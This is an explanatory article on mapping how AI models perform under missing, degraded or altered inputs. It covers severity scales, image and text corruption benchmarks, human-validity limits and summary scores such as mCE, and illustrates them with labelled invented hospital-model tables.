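# Mapping how robust an AI model is to missing, degraded and altered inputs

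## What is a map of a model's robustness?

A robustness map is a chart of how well an AI model performs when its inputs are incomplete, degraded or altered. Each point on the map stands for one set of conditions, such as "two blood tests missing" or "heavy blur and no depth sensor", and its value is the model's performance under them. Engineers draw these maps because a model can do well on the complete, clean data that most tests use but badly on the data it receives in use, where people leave form fields blank, cameras face the sun and users forget to mention things.

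Pedestrian automatic emergency braking is a deployed example. The system uses a forward-facing camera, sometimes with radar, to detect a person in the road, and brakes if the driver does not. On an unlit road at night, the camera loses most of the light it needs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reports in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* that these systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but have a negligible effect on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night. The 27% figure is correct, but a buyer who saw only that figure would not know that the systems make almost no difference on dark roads.

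### Terms

A *perturbation* is a controlled change to a model's input, such as blur, a typo or a deleted field. A *perturbation axis* is one kind of perturbation, varied from none to severe. *Severity* is the position on that axis, where zero means no change. A *configuration* is a choice of one severity on every axis. *Clean performance* is the model's performance when every severity is zero, and it is the figure developers usually publish.

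Robustness at a configuration *c* is the share of inputs that the model still handles correctly there:

$$R(c) = P\,[\,f(T_c(x)) \text{ is a correct response for } x\,]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is an input drawn from the population the model serves, and *T_c* is the change that configuration *c* makes to *x*. To measure *R(c)*, a tester applies the same change to a few hundred inputs and counts the outcomes. The *robustness map* is *R(c)* over every configuration in a stated space, whether measured or estimated. A *low-robustness region* is a set of configurations where *R(c)* falls below a stated threshold.

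Testers have to state the space they are testing because no one can test robustness in general. Awadid and Robert, in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, cite an international standards report that defines robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances". Their own procedure, written for a French industrial research programme, requires the tester to set numbers in advance for the intensity of perturbation and the largest tolerable departure from the model's normal behaviour at that intensity. It also lets the tester stop early when the departure is far too large. This is enough to decide a pass or a fail, but it leaves other intensities untested. They also mention the alternative of lowering the intensity step by step toward zero, which does produce a map.

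An accuracy surface is closely related to a robustness map. It gives a model's accuracy for each combination of attributes, such as indoors or outdoors and day or night. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) proposed that companies selling access to AI models publish this surface instead of one aggregate figure, which can be badly misleading. In the services that *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (2023) examines, mean accuracy is high and accuracy on the best combinations is nearly perfect, but accuracy around the bottom tenth of combinations is "abysmally low".

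An accuracy surface is made by sorting existing inputs, whereas a robustness map is made by altering them. Sorting photographs into day and night also sorts them by everything else that changes after dark, such as the traffic and the people outside. Darkening the same photographs isolates the effect of light, but an artificially darkened photograph may not look much like one taken at night.

### A small map

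Suppose a hospital model predicts, from vital signs and blood tests, whether a patient will need intensive care within a day. One axis of the map shows how many blood tests are deleted, and the other shows how much measurement error is added to the vital signs. The table gives the share of patients the model classifies correctly. All nine figures are invented.

| Blood tests deleted | No added error | Moderate error | Large error |
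|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Half | 91% | 87% | 71% |
| All | 86% | 74% | 52% |

With a threshold of 75%, the low-robustness region is the three cells in the lower right corner. A tester who varied one axis at a time would have filled in only the top row and the left column, where accuracy never drops below 86%, and would have missed the region. If the two losses added up, accuracy in the bottom right cell would be 80% (94 minus 8 minus 6). The further fall to 52% is an *interaction*, an effect of combined perturbations that their separate effects do not predict. The edge of the region is less certain than its middle. With 200 patients per cell, the 74% has a standard error of about three points, so that cell's true accuracy could easily be above the threshold.

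The model's overall accuracy at the hospital depends on how often each cell's conditions occur. If 97 of every 100 patients arrive with complete, exact records and the other three fall in the bottom right cell, overall accuracy is 92.7%, barely a point below the clean figure, even though the model is little better than a coin toss for those three patients.

Real maps are rarely so tidy. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h toward an adult mannequin on a crosswalk in the dark, and varied the road lighting and the mannequin's clothes. This is how much speed the Mazda CX-5 shed on average before impact, with low beams on:

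| Clothing | No road lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips on limbs and joints | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| White | about 34% | about 34% | about 34% |

Lighting helps a great deal when the pedestrian wears black and little when the pedestrian wears white. It makes no difference with the strips, which researchers designed to help human drivers recognise a walking figure. The Honda CR-V never slowed for the strips either, or for the jacket. Overall, the Honda hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. Yet Carrier Management (2025) reported that the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's standard night test. The dummies in that test wear black shirts and blue trousers, so the rating covers only about one row of a larger map.

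Kidd and Spivey ran at most three trials per condition, so the row of zeros is far better established than the difference between 53% and 58%. Their clothing axis has no natural order from none to severe, so a map can include it but nobody can draw a curve along it. The map also depends on the choice of measure. Any speed reduction below 100% means a collision, so the Mazda would look much worse on a map of collisions avoided than on this one.

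### Averages, worst cases and single inputs

The average of the nine invented cells is about 82% and the lowest is 52%. An average, preferably weighted by how often each condition occurs, estimates the total number of failures. The lowest cell gives the accuracy under the worst single condition. The share of inputs that the model handles correctly at every configuration is a stricter measure than either. It can't exceed the lowest cell and can be far lower, because the model may fail on different patients in different cells. In the invented table, it could be anywhere from 0% to 52%. To calculate it, a tester has to keep the results for each input as well as the totals for each cell.

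Language models show the same gap. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 families of four easy questions, asking each question six times. The questions in a family differ in names, clause order or the layout of a picture. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each averaged 85.8%. Part of that drop is expected, because sixteen attempts give more chances to fail than one. The error rates are also higher than in ordinary use, because the paper kept only questions that some model had already failed. The distribution of the failures is more informative. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts, while the other three variants had 11 failures in 324 attempts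 combined. A benchmark that used one variant from that family, chosen at random, would have had a three in four chance of missing the one that caused most of the failures.

Robustness can also be a property of one prediction. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper from aviation, rail and car engineers, call a network locally robust at an input if it gives the same answer for every input within a small distance. The answer doesn't have to be correct, so a model that makes the same wrong prediction about a patient for all nearby inputs still counts as locally robust there. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, give the example of an insurer whose model rejects an applicant. If the applicant objects, the insurer wants to show that slightly different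 entries on the form would have led to the same decision. Knowing that the model is robust for 90% of applicants isn't enough, because this applicant could be among the other 10%.

Robustness mapping deals with accidental changes to a model's input, including noise, broken sensors and blank fields. Much of the research on single predictions instead concerns attackers, who look for the smallest change to the input that flips the model's answer. Sensor noise or a typing error amounts to a random draw from some distribution of changes, so the quantity of interest is the probability that the draw flips the answer. Scher and Trügler argue that the size of the smallest change that flips the answer is not a valid measure of robustness to accidents, because noise may almost never move the input in that direction. They also cite experiments by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich in which image networks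 that resisted attacks were not necessarily robust to natural distortions.

### Changes that take the answer away

A person can still recognise a stop sign in a mildly blurred photograph, so a model that gets it wrong has failed. Deleting a blood test, however, can remove information the model needs. If two patients' remaining records are identical but only one of them will need intensive care, no model can classify both correctly without the deleted result. Some of the fall in accuracy down the left column of the invented table may therefore reflect a limit on what anyone could infer, rather than a fault in the model.

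Whether a perturbation removes information needed for the correct answer depends on the input and the severity, so the answer can change partway along an axis. Mild blur may leave a stop sign recognizable, but enough blur will erase it. Deleting a field may have no effect if the remaining fields already determine the answer. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) builds on this by training models to rely less on fields that are often missing.

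A blank can carry information. *Preserving Informative Presence*, a study of an AI early-warning score for hospital patients, compared a model that used five vital signs and age with one that also received a yes-or-no flag for whether anyone had ordered laboratory tests, but not the results. Adding the flag raised the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient who deteriorates above a random patient who does not, from 0.831 to 0.849. The flag helps because doctors order tests when they are worried. If a tester deletes results at random from complete records, the blanks carry no such information, and the resulting map may not show how the model would perform on the ward.

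At a configuration where the needed information is gone, the correct response may be *abstention*, which means declining to give a definite answer or asking for what is missing. Scoring should then count a confident guess as a failure, even if it is occasionally right. It should also count declining to answer as a failure at configurations where the answer is still available, because otherwise a model that always abstained would have a perfect map.

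Abstention can cause problems that a map of single cases will not show. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, with delayed responses adding to the congestion. Each request may have been sensible for the car that sent it, but the backlog formed because the whole fleet lost the same input at once.

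### Roots in software testing

Fault injection is the practice of deliberately causing faults in a system to see what happens. Engineers have done this since the 1970s, when they shorted connections on circuit boards. In the 1990s, the Ballista project at Carnegie Mellon University applied it to operating systems by calling their functions with every combination of valid and invalid arguments. For example, a call that reads a file takes three arguments, so combining seven file handles, nine memory buffers and eight lengths gives 504 tests.

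In *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, Koopman, Sung and colleagues plotted the results as "response regions", which are recognisably robustness maps. For one function in the QNX operating system, failures clustered where an invalid buffer address was combined with an open file, but the function responded correctly to the same address when the file was closed. Koopman and colleagues also declined to reduce the results to one score, because users differ in which failures hurt them. FTX, a system for high-availability computers, was much more robust overall, but QNX did better on what they called Silent failures, where the system should report an error and does not.

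Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) soon worked at a larger scale in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components*, testing up to 233 functions on ten operating systems and finding average failure rates between 10% and 23% per function. When a function had too many combinations of arguments to run, they sampled 5,000 at random. In their comparisons, the sampled failure rate was within one percentage point of the exhaustive rate, but a random sample can still miss a small cluster of failures. Testing arguments in combination also exposed failures that varying one or two at a time would have missed.

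Ballista could test so much because it only required that a function not crash or hang. Checking this doesn't require a description of what the function should do, but without one Ballista did not detect Silent failures. The method is harder to apply to AI models, which seldom crash on a bad input and usually return an ordinary-looking answer. Nearly all their failures are Silent, and finding them requires an answer key. Corruption benchmarks for image models, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019, distort photographs that already have labels and reuse those labels, since a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. If the decisive test is deleted from a patient record, the old label still records what happened to the patient, but somebody has to decide whether the model should have answered at all.

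## Which perturbations should be tested, and how is their severity measured?

The axes of a robustness map should come from the conditions a system will meet in use. The stated conditions of use set the outer limits. A delivery robot that works outdoors all year needs axes for rain and low light, while one that stays in a warehouse may not. Fault logs show which sensors drop out and for how long. Incident reports add conditions that nobody planned for, such as San Francisco's dark traffic signals. Hazard analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a system could fail, can identify conditions that haven't occurred yet.

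### From a condition to a number

Before a program can simulate a dirty lens, the tester has to work out how dirt changes the picture. It blocks some patches and blurs others. The tester then finds or writes a program that does the same to a clean photograph, and picks a number that sets how strong the effect is, such as the share of the lens covered by dirt.

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is an open-source collection of such programs from the software company Kitware. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* matches conditions to programs and their parameters. For water on the lens, it lists a program that draws droplets and takes their number and range of sizes as parameters. For dirt, it describes the effect but lists no program, although an earlier version of the NRTK table suggested one called Spatter from another library. Drawing new specks on every image would also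 be unrealistic, because real dirt stays in the same place from one video frame to the next.

The same steps work for other inputs. The table gives one example from each of the main families of perturbation.

| Family | Condition in use | What the program does | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | Fog | Fades the picture toward the colour of the sky | Density of the fog |
| Sensor fault | Part of a camera chip fails | Blanks out columns of pixels | Number of columns |
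| Text edit | A user types in a hurry | Swaps neighbouring letters | Swaps per 100 letters |
| Absent field | Nobody ordered a blood test | Deletes the result from the record | Number of fields deleted |
| Tool failure | A database that an AI agent relies on is down | Sends the agent an error instead of data | Share of requests that fail |

A single number describes the severity of missing fields or tool failures only crudely. Deleting three blood tests may matter a little or a lot depending on which three, so a tester may prefer to give each field its own axis with two positions, present and absent. The missingness mechanism, the process that decides which inputs are absent, matters too. A broken tool can return an error message, nothing, or yesterday's data as if they were current. An agent can notice the error message, but the old data look like any other data, so a test that only sends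 errors covers the easiest case.

### ImageNet-C and CheckList

Most image suites derive from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They started with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and wrote programs to apply 15 corruptions at five severities each, producing 75 altered versions of the test set. The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. They chose corruptions that are common in natural images and named a cause for most of them, such as low light for Gaussian noise and ice on the lens for frost. They also added variation within each type, so that no two fog clouds are the same, and asked researchers not to train networks on the corruptions.

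Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Their benchmark instead gives all 15 corruption types and all five severity levels equal weight, after adjusting for difficulty, because nobody had data on those frequencies.

Researchers still use ImageNet-C, but not always at the same severity levels. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) follows earlier work in testing only at level 5. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object, so the two studies have no severity level in common.

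Newer suites mostly keep some of the old corruptions and add sensor faults. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (Zhang, Prasse and colleagues, 2026) combines four ImageNet-C corruptions with six sensor-level ones. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, has 23 corruptions at three levels, including stuck pixels. The largest collection covered here is COCO-Degradation, from *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), with 19 corruptions in the style of ImageNet-C, 24 from research on image quality and 16 camera or system failures. The additions matter for missing inputs because none of ImageNet-C's original 15 corruptions blanks out a whole region of the picture.

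For language models, the equivalent starting point is CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted from software testing in *Beyond Accuracy*. CheckList is a grid in which each row is a capability, such as handling negation or typos, and each column is a type of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with known answers. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer, and a directional test makes one that should affect it in a known way. The last two don't need labelled data because they only compare the model's answers before and after the change.

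In late 2019 Ribeiro and colleagues ran CheckList's grid of tests on commercial models that judge whether a text is positive or negative, using tweets to airlines. Swapping two neighbouring letters caused failures in 5.6% of tests for Microsoft's model, 10.2% for Google's and 10.4% for Amazon's. Replacing one place name with another, such as Cuba with Canada, caused more failures, at 7.0%, 20.8% and 14.8% respectively. Testing only damaged text would have missed the place-name failures. In a user study, people with CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

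CheckList applies most of its changes at a single strength, so it doesn't show how a model's performance varies with severity. A tester can measure this for typos by increasing the number of character swaps. Later suites such as IBM's *Natural Robustness metric* (2025) cover similar edits, including typos, letter case, punctuation and paraphrase, all of which leave the content of the question intact. Deleting a fact requires something closer to a directional test, in which the model is expected to ask for the missing fact instead of answering.

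### Three scales for severity

Arbitrary levels are the easiest scale to make. The designer picks a few parameter values that look mild, moderate and severe, and numbers them. The steps between levels can differ from one perturbation to another, even within one suite. In *CrowdCC*, moderate Gaussian noise is 2.5 times as strong as light noise, but the moderate setting for noise along pixel columns is four times the light one.

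Severity measured in physical units, such as lux, pixels of blur or minutes of lost signal, can be compared with conditions in a real place. For example, a road authority can measure whether a crosswalk gets 20 lux. Pixels of blur are a less useful unit, because five pixels of blur damage a small image far more than a large one.

A third scale is frequency in recorded data, where an event's severity is the share of recorded events that are no worse. A map on this scale shows directly how much of normal use falls in a low-robustness region. However, the scale requires good logs and changes from site to site. It also compresses rare, severe events into a short stretch at the end of the axis, where they are easy to overlook.

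The choice of severity scale can change how a robustness map looks even when the model and the results stay the same. Suppose a hospital model relies on a bedside monitor that sometimes loses its signal.

| Level | Minutes of lost signal | Recorded outages no longer than this | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 94% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 93% |
| 2 | 5 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 20 | 98% | 78% |
| 4 | 60 | 100% | 60% |

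With a threshold of 75% and straight lines between the points, the model becomes unacceptable after about 27 minutes. This failure point is the same however the axis is scaled, because stretching an axis never moves a configuration across the threshold. The low-robustness region takes up 21% of the axis when it is marked in levels, 56% when it is marked in minutes, and less than 2% when it is marked by frequency. The region's share of the map therefore depends on the scale, as does an unweighted average over the map.

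### Physical parameters in NRTK

NRTK (2026) lets testers define perturbations in physical terms by setting the camera's focal length, aperture and pixel pitch (the spacing between light sensors on the chip), then calculates how the image would change. It builds on pyBSM, an open-source model of how light passes through the air and into a camera, and is particularly suited to satellite and aerial images. It reached version 1.0 in April 2026, with funding from the US Defense Department's AI office.

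Simple geometry shows why this is useful. If a camera looks straight down, the width of ground that one pixel covers is

$$\text{width} = \frac{\text{height} \times \text{pixel pitch}}{\text{focal length}}$$

With a pixel pitch of 5 micrometres and a focal length of 50 cm, a pixel covers 10 cm from a height of 10 km, so a four-metre car is 40 pixels long. From 20 km it is 20 pixels long. If a detector starts missing cars at 20 pixels, the operator can work out how much lower to fly or how much longer a lens to buy, which they couldn't do from a result like "fails at blur level 3". Engineers can also use these measurements to simulate images from a camera that hasn't been built yet and test the detector on them.

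Some NRTK parameters aren't physical quantities. For example, the brightness program takes a multiplier, and 0.5 halves the brightness, as checkmaite's *NRTK Tutorial* explains. NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module* only approximates the way haze scatters light. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* advises testers to match a parameter's range to real operating limits. A physical unit makes this possible but doesn't guarantee that the chosen range is realistic.

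Setting a perturbation to a realistic value also doesn't guarantee a realistic image. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) calls the perturbations "indicative rather than authoritative", and in February 2026 it listed the comparison with real degraded images as still in progress. It also warns that adding blur and then noise to a finished photograph may not reproduce their combined effect when they occur at once in the air and the sensor.

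### Level 3 on one axis and level 3 on another

Two programs can use the same name for a perturbation but apply different amounts of it at the same severity level. Becker and colleagues compared the "Gaussian Blur" in ImageNet-C with one from image-quality research. Both have levels 1 to 5, but the amounts of blur differ because one set of levels was meant to stress models and the other to look evenly spaced to people. Severity levels are even harder to align across different kinds of perturbation. In *CrowdCC*, blurring the distant part of a scene caused an average degradation of 18% at the light level and 182% at the high one, while the degradation from several other corruptions barely increased between levels.

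Some suites try to fix this by measuring how much each level changes the image. A common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the altered image moves away from the original:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images' pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Covering a tenth of a photograph with a patch that is off by 100 brightness steps gives an MSE of 1,000 and a PSNR of about 18. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 32 steps to every pixel gives almost the same PSNR, even though the patch leaves nine tenths of the photograph unchanged.

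Zhang and colleagues set their severity levels with PSNR and SSIM, a related measure of structural similarity. At level 5, their three image classifiers correctly classified 5% to 9% of ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise and 47% to 54% of those with masked patches. Correcting the levels to suit one model may not suit another. On a set of bird photographs, fog was the mildest corruption for one of the three classifiers, and a form of pixel dropout was the mildest for the other two.

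On a map with noise levels on one axis and masking levels on the other, the low-robustness region would lie mostly along the noise axis. That could mean the model performs poorly under noise, or that the designer chose stronger noise than masking. Printing the parameter values beside the levels lets a reader check. Becker and colleagues keep the original levels and publish PSNR and two other measures alongside them. They present these measures as descriptions of the image, not as predictions of task difficulty.

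### When nobody could answer

If noise has erased a stop sign, a model's failure to read it shows little about the model. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. Under this rule, each severity axis has a natural end point where inputs stop being valid, and people can help find it.

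Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) ran that experiment with about 2,000 online workers in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Each worker saw a photograph for a fifth of a second and said whether it contained a car. For each of eight perturbations, they looked for the point on a 0-to-1 scale of visual change at which human accuracy dropped significantly. People tolerated defocus blur up to 0.98 but shifts in colour only up to 0.48, which is more evidence that equal amounts of visual change don't make images equally hard to recognise. Measured against these human limits, ImageNet-C's settings were too harsh for brightness and too lenient for defocus blur, frost and Gaussian noise.

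None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested kept its clean performance across the human range with 95% confidence. The shortfalls were often small. The widely used ResNet50, for example, lost less than half a percentage point under Gaussian noise. The human limits also come from one easy task and may not hold for harder ones, since a person who can spot a car through heavy blur may be unable to tell which model of car it is.

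*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for estimating motion and depth, used a quicker check. Participants saw a clean image and three corrupted versions, and picked the version that looked most "reasonably" corrupted. They agreed with the designers' choice 87% of the time. This is decent evidence that the corrupted images look plausible, but the participants didn't estimate motion or depth from them.

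Human checks are slow, so some testers use automatic validators. The two that Riccio and Tonella studied train a neural network to compress and rebuild the model's training images, and reject any test image that the network rebuilds badly. Their verdicts matched those of human assessors 78% of the time. With handwritten digits, they accepted only 35% of the images from one test generator, whereas people accepted 81%. The digits were readable, but the backgrounds were no longer pure black as in the training data. Validators like these will tend to reject readable but degraded images, which are the ones a robustness tester most wants to keep.

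With ImageNet photographs, the validators made the opposite mistake and accepted every image. Human assessors looked at 20 images from one generator, agreed on only ten, and rejected four of those as meaningless. A valid image can also have the wrong label. Among generated pictures of house numbers that people found readable, only 38% on average still showed the original digit. The rest showed other digits, so a model that read them correctly would have been marked wrong.

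Human ability is a poor measure of severity for some inputs. A radar can detect things that no driver can see, and a doctor can't tell from half a patient record whether the remaining fields are enough to predict what will happen. Tests can also go beyond the limit of human ability. A car that drives into thick fog still has to do something, so a tester can keep such configurations and count abstention as the correct response.

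### Finding the axes nobody thought of

A robustness map covers only the perturbations that its designers included. For example, of the 20 risks that NRTK's catalogue describes in detail, eight have an NRTK program. Those eight include all five optical risks but none of the six data-integrity risks, such as interrupted video, unstable frame rates and incorrect metadata. The gaps are largely in missing inputs, perhaps because the tools grew out of programs for altering single pictures.

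The most systematic way to look for omissions is a hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Engineers split a system into parts, list each part's parameters, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "less", "part of" and "other than". Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*, following the light from its source through the air and off objects to the camera and the algorithm. They combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which gave 884 pairs. The work took a year and produced 947 entries, since one pair can suggest several hazards. For example, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* combines "no" with the number of light sources to describe a camera that receives no light but may still produce a false image from its own thermal noise. Testing darkness with a plain black image would miss this hazard.

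Hu and colleagues used the checklist to choose their axes. They started with 50 perturbations from existing software, kept the 45 that matched a hazard, dropped those they couldn't vary continuously, and tested eight. This method ties each axis to a hazard but can leave other hazards untested. They also had to exclude all checklist entries about timing, because editing a single image can't reproduce them.

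The checklist can also be used to find gaps in existing datasets. Zendel (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, compared it with datasets for depth perception and listed the test cases they lacked. Zendel, Huemer and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis*, extended the checklist to lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and found that cameras and lidar share many risk factors. A robustness map built by degrading only one of the two sensors at a time would leave out the conditions that degrade both.

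Becker and colleagues offer a smaller grid, which sorts perturbations by where they arise and how they look. Blur, for example, can come from the lens, from movement or from the camera's own software. Sorting a test suite by cause can therefore reveal that it covers only one kind of blur.

Other methods don't need a list of perturbations. *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents a web tool in which an expert moves sliders to change a 3D scene and watches the predictions change. Removing the texture from a 3D model of a dog led a standard network to classify it as a piggy bank. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) examines consecutive video frames, where small natural changes can flip a prediction. Other researchers have trained generative models to produce natural perturbations. They argue, as *Built-in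 Elastic Transformations for Improved Robustness* (2021) recounts, that no one could write all such perturbations down as formulas. Video and generative models still depend on recorded data, so a fault that has never been recorded is more likely to turn up in a hazard analysis.

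## How do test results become a robustness curve and a score?

A robustness curve shows how a model's performance changes along one perturbation axis. To draw one, a tester freezes the model and any software that cleans the data or fills in blanks before the model sees it, because a change to either can change the curve. The tester then perturbs the same set of inputs at a series of severities and plots the model's score at each one. A horizontal line marks the lowest acceptable performance, and the tester notes where the curve crosses it.

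The hospital model falls below 75% accuracy after about 27 minutes without its bedside monitor signal. The table compares it with a second invented model, which is less accurate on complete data but relies less on the monitor.

| Minutes of lost signal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 86% |
| 1 | 93% | 85% |
| 5 | 90% | 83% |
| 20 | 78% | 77% |
| 60 | 60% | 70% |

With straight lines between the points, Model B falls below 75% after about 31 minutes, and the two curves cross at about 24 minutes. These figures are rough because there are no tests between 20 and 60 minutes, and accuracy might hold steady for half an hour and then collapse. Extra tests are most useful near the threshold, such as at 25, 30 and 40 minutes. A curve can rise again at higher severities, for instance if an hour-long gap makes the software switch to a backup sensor but a one-minute gap does not.

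### Summary scores

Curves are hard to compare when there are dozens of models and perturbations, so most benchmarks reduce each curve to a number. If *R(s)* is accuracy at severity *s*, and the tester tried *S* severities above zero, two common summaries are

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R(s), \qquad \text{share retained} = \frac{\text{mean accuracy}}{R(0)}$$

A worst-case score uses the lowest *R(s)* instead of the mean.

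| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94% | 86% | A |
| Mean accuracy over the four outages | 80% | 79% | A |
| Share of clean accuracy retained | 85% | 92% | B |
| Lowest accuracy | 60% | 70% | B |
| Outage that brings accuracy down to 75% | 27 min | 31 min | B |

In the hospital's records, 98% of outages last 20 minutes or less. Model A is more accurate for all of those, so it would make fewer mistakes overall, but Model B would be safer in a long outage. The hospital could also use Model A and switch to Model B after 24 minutes, an option that can be seen in the curves but not in any single score.

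The share of clean accuracy retained is the easiest of these scores to misread, because a model with low clean accuracy can still score well on it. For example, a model that ignores its inputs and always gives the same answer retains 100% of its clean accuracy.

ImageNet-C, the benchmark of distorted photographs, uses a different ratio. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors on each corruption by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012:

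$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

Here *E* is the error rate at severity *s* of corruption *c*. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 corruption errors, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and a lower score is better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rates is meant to stop the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also makes every later model's score depend on AlexNet's particular weaknesses. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists AlexNet's error rates as 88.6% for Gaussian noise and 56.5% for brightness. An extra percentage point of error on brightness therefore raises a model's average corruption error 1.57 times as much as an extra point on noise. Suppose one model has errors of 60% on noise and 30% on brightness, and another has 55% and 34%. The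 second has the lower average error (44.5% against 45%), but the first has the lower average corruption error (60.4 against 61.1).

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing. In their results, the newer network ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, a large improvement on AlexNet, yet the relative scores suggest that robustness itself declined from AlexNet to the ResNet family. Both can be true because, for example, Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error from 23.9% to about 71%, a rise of 47 points, and AlexNet's from 43.5% to 88.6%, a rise of 45 points. ResNet-50 makes fewer errors but loses slightly more accuracy. However, AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. ResNet-50 retains about 38% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet only 20%, so ResNet-50 does better on this measure.

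### When curves cross

In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed plotting error against attack size, because research on deliberate attacks usually reported error at only one size. For each size, their curve shows the share of inputs that an attacker can make the model get wrong with a change no larger than that. The curve never falls as the size increases, because a higher limit still allows every smaller change.

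In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) showed that the ranking of two classifiers can reverse when the size of the change to the input differs. They compared published image classifiers on a standard set of small photographs. With changes of up to 1/255 of the brightness range per pixel, a classifier trained on attacked images had an error of 38%, against 43% for one trained with a "robust loss". With changes of up to 4/255, the classifier trained on attacked images did worse, with an error of 68% against 57%. Both sizes were within the range that researchers normally used. Of 22 papers on the subject from three major conferences, 12 reported results at only one size.

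When a score is taken at one severity, developers can also tune a model to that severity, and the whole curve makes this visible. Risse and colleagues found that, on two of the data sets they tested, the curve changed slope at about the attack size used in training. They suggest that this could be overfitting, in which training moves the model's decision boundaries only just beyond that size.

### Levene and Harris's noise curves

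Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, draw curves for accidental noise in numerical data. They scale the noise to each input's normal variation, so a noise level of 0.1 means a tenth of a standard deviation. Every random draw of noise gives a slightly different error, so they repeat the test many times and find the error that 95% of the draws stay within. The height of the curve is this bound divided by the clean error:

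$$y(\sigma) = \frac{\min\{\theta : P(\text{MSE}_\sigma \le \theta) \ge 0.95\}}{\text{MSE}_0}$$

MSE is the mean squared error of the predictions, σ is the noise level, and a height of 2 means that the error has doubled. The 95% accounts only for random variation in the noise, not for random variation in which records are in the test set. This is a serious omission for two of the five data sets, which have only 31 records each. Levene and Harris treat those two as a proof of concept and test the networks on the same data used to train them.

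They fit each curve with a Gompertz function, an S-shaped formula often used for growth:

$$f(\sigma) = d + (a-d)\,e^{-e^{-b(\sigma-c)}}$$

The curve starts from a floor *d* and levels off at a ceiling *a*. Its steepness is *b*, and it rises fastest at noise level *c*. The fits are very close. From each one Levene and Harris read off the noise level at which the error doubles, and the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before its steepest point. They also calculate a robustness index from 0 to 1, where higher is supposed to be better. These are the results with noise on every numerical input:

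| Data set | Noise that doubles the error | Noise at the knee | Error at the knee, as a multiple of clean error | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths by year | 0.05 | 0.41 | 17.6 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.07 | 0.26 | 6.8 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer diagnosis | 0.30 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease diagnosis | More than 1 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.28 |
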